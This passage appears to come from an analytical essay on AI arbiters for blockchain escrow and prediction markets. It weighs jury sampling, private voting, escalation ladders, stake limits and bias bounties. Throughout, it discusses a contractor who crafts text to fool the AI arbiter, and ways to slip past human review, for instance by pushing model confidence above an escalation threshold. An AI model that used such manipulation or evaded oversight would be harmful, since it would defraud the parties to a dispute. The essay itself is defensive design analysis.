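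*Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation staff member, compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but only has time to grade 100. Many models grade all 1,000, and the teacher's grades determine which model to trust with the rest. The models' owners don't know which 100 the teacher has graded, so their models have to do well on all 1,000. The foundation tried this in a project called Deep Funding. Models estimated how much each of about 4,300 pieces of software contributed to Ethereum, and 50 to 70 jurors compared a small share of them. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the software's developers, and another $30,000 went to the models' owners in proportion to each model's weight in the final combination.

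This largely avoids the choice between an arbiter that nobody can verify and one that an attacker can copy. A closed model can take part without anybody checking its weights, because the jury judges only its answers. If the contractor's statement fools one model, the owner of a better model can profit by submitting the right ruling. In the terms of Buterin's 2024 essay, the models are players in a game whose rules include the human jury.

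However, random sampling, like random audits of a closed model, is weak against a single theft. If the jury checks one dispute in ten and a model's owner could gain $50,000 from a false ruling, deterring the owner would take a bond of more than $450,000, because the gains from nine undetected thefts would cover the loss of a smaller bond when the jury caught one. Buterin's version reduces this problem by letting anyone trigger a check, which the client will probably do. But then the jury will hear most of the disputes that matter, and the random sample will mainly serve to rank the models.

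### What human checks cost in practice

Deep Funding shows how hard it is to get good human judgments. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of the jurors' software, the trial run collected about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors in nine months. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences. In the median answer, one project was five times as valuable as the other, but the ratio that best fitted all the answers together was 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which would have given that project roughly a quarter of all the money.

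If every comparison had a right answer and jurors erred independently, a disagreement rate of 40% would mean that each juror was right about 72% of the time and a majority of five about 87% of the time. That is no better than the leading models' agreement with UMA, and a jury with that accuracy could not be used to tell a good arbiter from a very good one without a large sample. Deciding which software matters more to Ethereum is probably more subjective than most contract disputes, so a jury in the escrow might do better.

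The developer rebuilt the software and opened it to the public in December 2025, with publicity from Buterin. About 50 people logged in and roughly 20 finished. The best data came from one-on-one sessions, which don't scale, and the developer concluded that the main constraint was motivation. These jurors were volunteers, so fees like those Kleros pays would help. At Polymarket's rate of about 250 disputes a month in early 2026, having five jurors check one in ten disputes would take 125 judgments a month, compared with the trial run's average of 72.

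The new software showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project and a model's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, but the suggestions are a problem if the jurors' answers are used to test models, because models similar to the one making the suggestions will tend to score well. A jury that checks an arbiter should see the evidence before any model's opinion.

Human checks also take time. A smart contract can hold the $50,000 until the jury has finished, or it can pay at once and recover what it can from the bonds if the jury disagrees.

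### Bribery and private voting

A party who can identify the jurors can try to buy their votes. In May 2026 Buterin welcomed prediction markets' move towards oracles without financial stakes and said that private voting should come next, according to MEXC's *Buterin warns oracles are prediction markets' biggest security weakness* (2026). UMA's votes are secret only until the reveal, after which a briber can see who voted as agreed. In a fully private vote, a zero-knowledge proof can show that an eligible person voted and that the count is right without revealing that person's choice, so a briber cannot check how they voted.

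This protection is incomplete, because a voter might hand over the secret key that controls the vote or vote while the briber watches. A briber can also promise every juror a payment if the contractor wins, which requires no knowledge of individual votes. Private voting would also make conflicts of interest harder to detect. Journalists found those among UMA's voters by matching public votes to trading accounts, which they couldn't have done with secret votes. A system that hides votes therefore needs some other way to exclude people with a stake in the outcome, such as drawing jurors at random from people who have proved that they hold no position.

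Buterin has also proposed using AI to help voters. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he named privacy and decision fatigue as the two main obstacles to collective decisions on blockchains. (A DAO is an organisation whose members govern it through a blockchain.) The following month he called the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he would instead give each person a private model, trained on that person's writing and stated values, to vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones to its owner. Rodrigues (2026) adds that the plan would hide voters' identities to prevent coercion and bribery.

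Such agents could raise turnout, but they might undermine human review of an AI arbiter. Gensyn's formula assumes that honest voters correct the model's mistakes. If most voters' agents run the same model as the arbiter, or a similar one, a statement that fools the arbiter will probably fool the voters too. The owners would have to decide disputes like the escrow one themselves, which is the tiring work the agents were meant to spare them.

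### From a cheap model to an expensive one to people

Gensyn suggests a ladder in which a cheap model rules first, either party can pay to move the dispute to a more expensive model, and people vote only as a last resort. For the first step, Kota reports that UMA's experimental OOTruthBot is right about 90% of the time at roughly half a cent per answer. Suppose a stronger model costs $5 per dispute and a human jury costs $500. If 20% of disputes go to the stronger model and a quarter of those go on to the jury, the average cost is about $26 per dispute, of which $25 pays for the jury.

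ResolveX, a hackathon project listed by Chainlink, uses the model's confidence to decide which disputes to escalate. If confidence is above 90%, the market settles within about a minute. Otherwise, it goes to a vote. Its developers assume that AI can settle 80% of markets this way. This saves time when nobody is trying to manipulate the model, but an attacker who can raise its confidence above the threshold also prevents people from reviewing the case.

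It is safer to let the losing party appeal for a fee that is refunded if they win, but the right fee depends on the size of the claim. If the fee is $500, a customer with a $60 complaint should appeal only if the chance of winning is above 89%, while a contractor who deserves to lose $50,000 should appeal if the jury has even a 1% chance of making a mistake. If the jury is right 87% of the time, discouraging that contractor would take a fee of about $7,500, which a client who lost the first ruling might not be able to raise. An escalation ladder therefore saves money mostly on small claims and obvious cases, and nearly every large dispute will still go to human review.

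Some systems increase the bond with each new objection. *Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* uses this so that a persistent manipulator loses exponentially growing sums. If bonds started at $500 and doubled each time, ten losing bonds in a row would cost $511,500. Escalating bonds work better for prices than for contracts, because anybody can compare a reported price with the market and profit by correcting it. In a dispute over the word "reliably", strangers may not be confident enough to back the client, and the richer party could win by outlasting the other.

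### Limiting the money one arbiter can decide

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, designed a voting system in which the stake behind a market determines how much money that market can safely hold. Their rule is

required stake = possible gain from a false result / share of the vote needed to force it

If a false result is worth $1 million and forcing it takes half the votes, the voters must put at least $2 million at risk. An attacker with half that stake would then lose as much as the fraud brought in. The same tokens can back several markets at once, so the protocol also adds up each voter's obligations. If a voter with $100,000 were responsible for $40,000 in each of three markets, at least one market would have to wait. Markets that need more stake than the whole system has can go straight to a trusted reviewer.

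Liu and colleagues don't use an AI arbiter, but their rule shows how much stake Gensyn's high threshold would require. At a 95% threshold, overturning a correct ruling in the escrow takes 95% of the votes, so about $53,000 of stake is enough protection. Blocking the correction of a wrong ruling takes only 5% of the votes, so protecting against that requires $1 million. The system needs the larger stake because nobody knows in advance whether the ruling will be right.

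The protocol's contract pays out after the first vote but keeps the winning voters' stake locked. Anyone can then post a bond and appeal to the reviewer, who can take the stake of those who voted for a false result and use it to compensate the victims. The review never reverses the payment. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that the protocol accepted needed at most about $120 in voter rewards under the main assumptions, and less than $500 if checking the evidence was expensive. These amounts are affordable for the escrow but not for a $60 complaint. The security proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result, which is plausible when the loser has $50,000 at stake. It also assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly and that every question has a clear answer, and this last assumption excludes many of the disputes for which people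 want an arbiter.

Buterin's January 2026 post gives a broader limit. Attacking a token-based oracle can't cost more than all its tokens are worth, so the oracle can't safely decide larger sums. Its users also ultimately pay to keep the tokens valuable. If holders expect a return of 5% a year, an oracle that protects $100 million needs to earn them at least $5 million a year.

An AI arbiter has no token whose value sets a limit, so its designers have to choose the limit themselves. They could start from the cost of an attack. If finding a winning statement costs about $1,000, a model that decides alone is a poor choice for disputes worth much more than that. A limit on each dispute isn't enough, because the contractor could split a $50,000 job into 50 jobs of $1,000 and use the same wording in each. The limit therefore has to cover the total value of the disputes a given model decides within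 some period, after which people review a sample of its rulings before it can release more money.

### Paying people to report attacks

Someone who finds a way to fool an arbiter can use it or report it. Gensyn suggests "bias bounties", which are rewards for finding systematic errors in a model. The reward has to compete with what the finder could gain by fraud. Suppose the contractor has found a statement that fools the arbiter 90% of the time. Without it, the contractor would lose the $50,000, and if the fraud fails, the contractor forfeits a $500 bond. The contractor has already paid to find the statement, so that cost doesn't affect the choice.

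If human review misses 60% of the false rulings, an attempted theft succeeds 54% of the time and is worth 0.54 × $50,000 − 0.46 × $500 = $26,770 on average. The table compares this with other cases and a reward of $10,000. The figures are illustrative and leave out the risk of prosecution.

| Situation | False rulings that survive review | Disputes the attack can be used in | Expected gain from theft | Does $10,000 compete? |
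|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak review | 60% | 1 | $26,770 | No |
| Strong review | 10% | 1 | $4,045 | Yes |
| Strong review, reusable attack | 10% | 100 | $404,500 | No |
| Strong review, reusable attack, $100,000 limit on the model | 10% | 2 | $8,090 | Yes |

A reward is therefore much more useful alongside human review and a limit on the total value of the disputes a model decides. Without the limit, a default arbiter used in thousands of contracts would need a reward of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A researcher who isn't a party to any dispute may report an attack for less, but could also sell it to someone who is a party.

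The parties can't easily repair an arbiter they have committed to, so their contract would also need a clause that sends disputes to a human jury once somebody has demonstrated a working attack. If the weights are public, anyone with the suspect text can confirm a report by running the arbiter with and without it. The person who found the attack could first publish a commitment to it and show the text only to the reviewers, so that others couldn't copy the attack before the clause took effect.

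A contractor who expected to lose could abuse the clause by reporting a trivial weakness just to get a different judge. Requiring a bond with each report would discourage this. Defining an attack is harder. A paragraph arguing that "reliably" means "on properly formed files" could have come from 100,000 private trials or from an hour with a good lawyer, and no one could tell which from the text alone.
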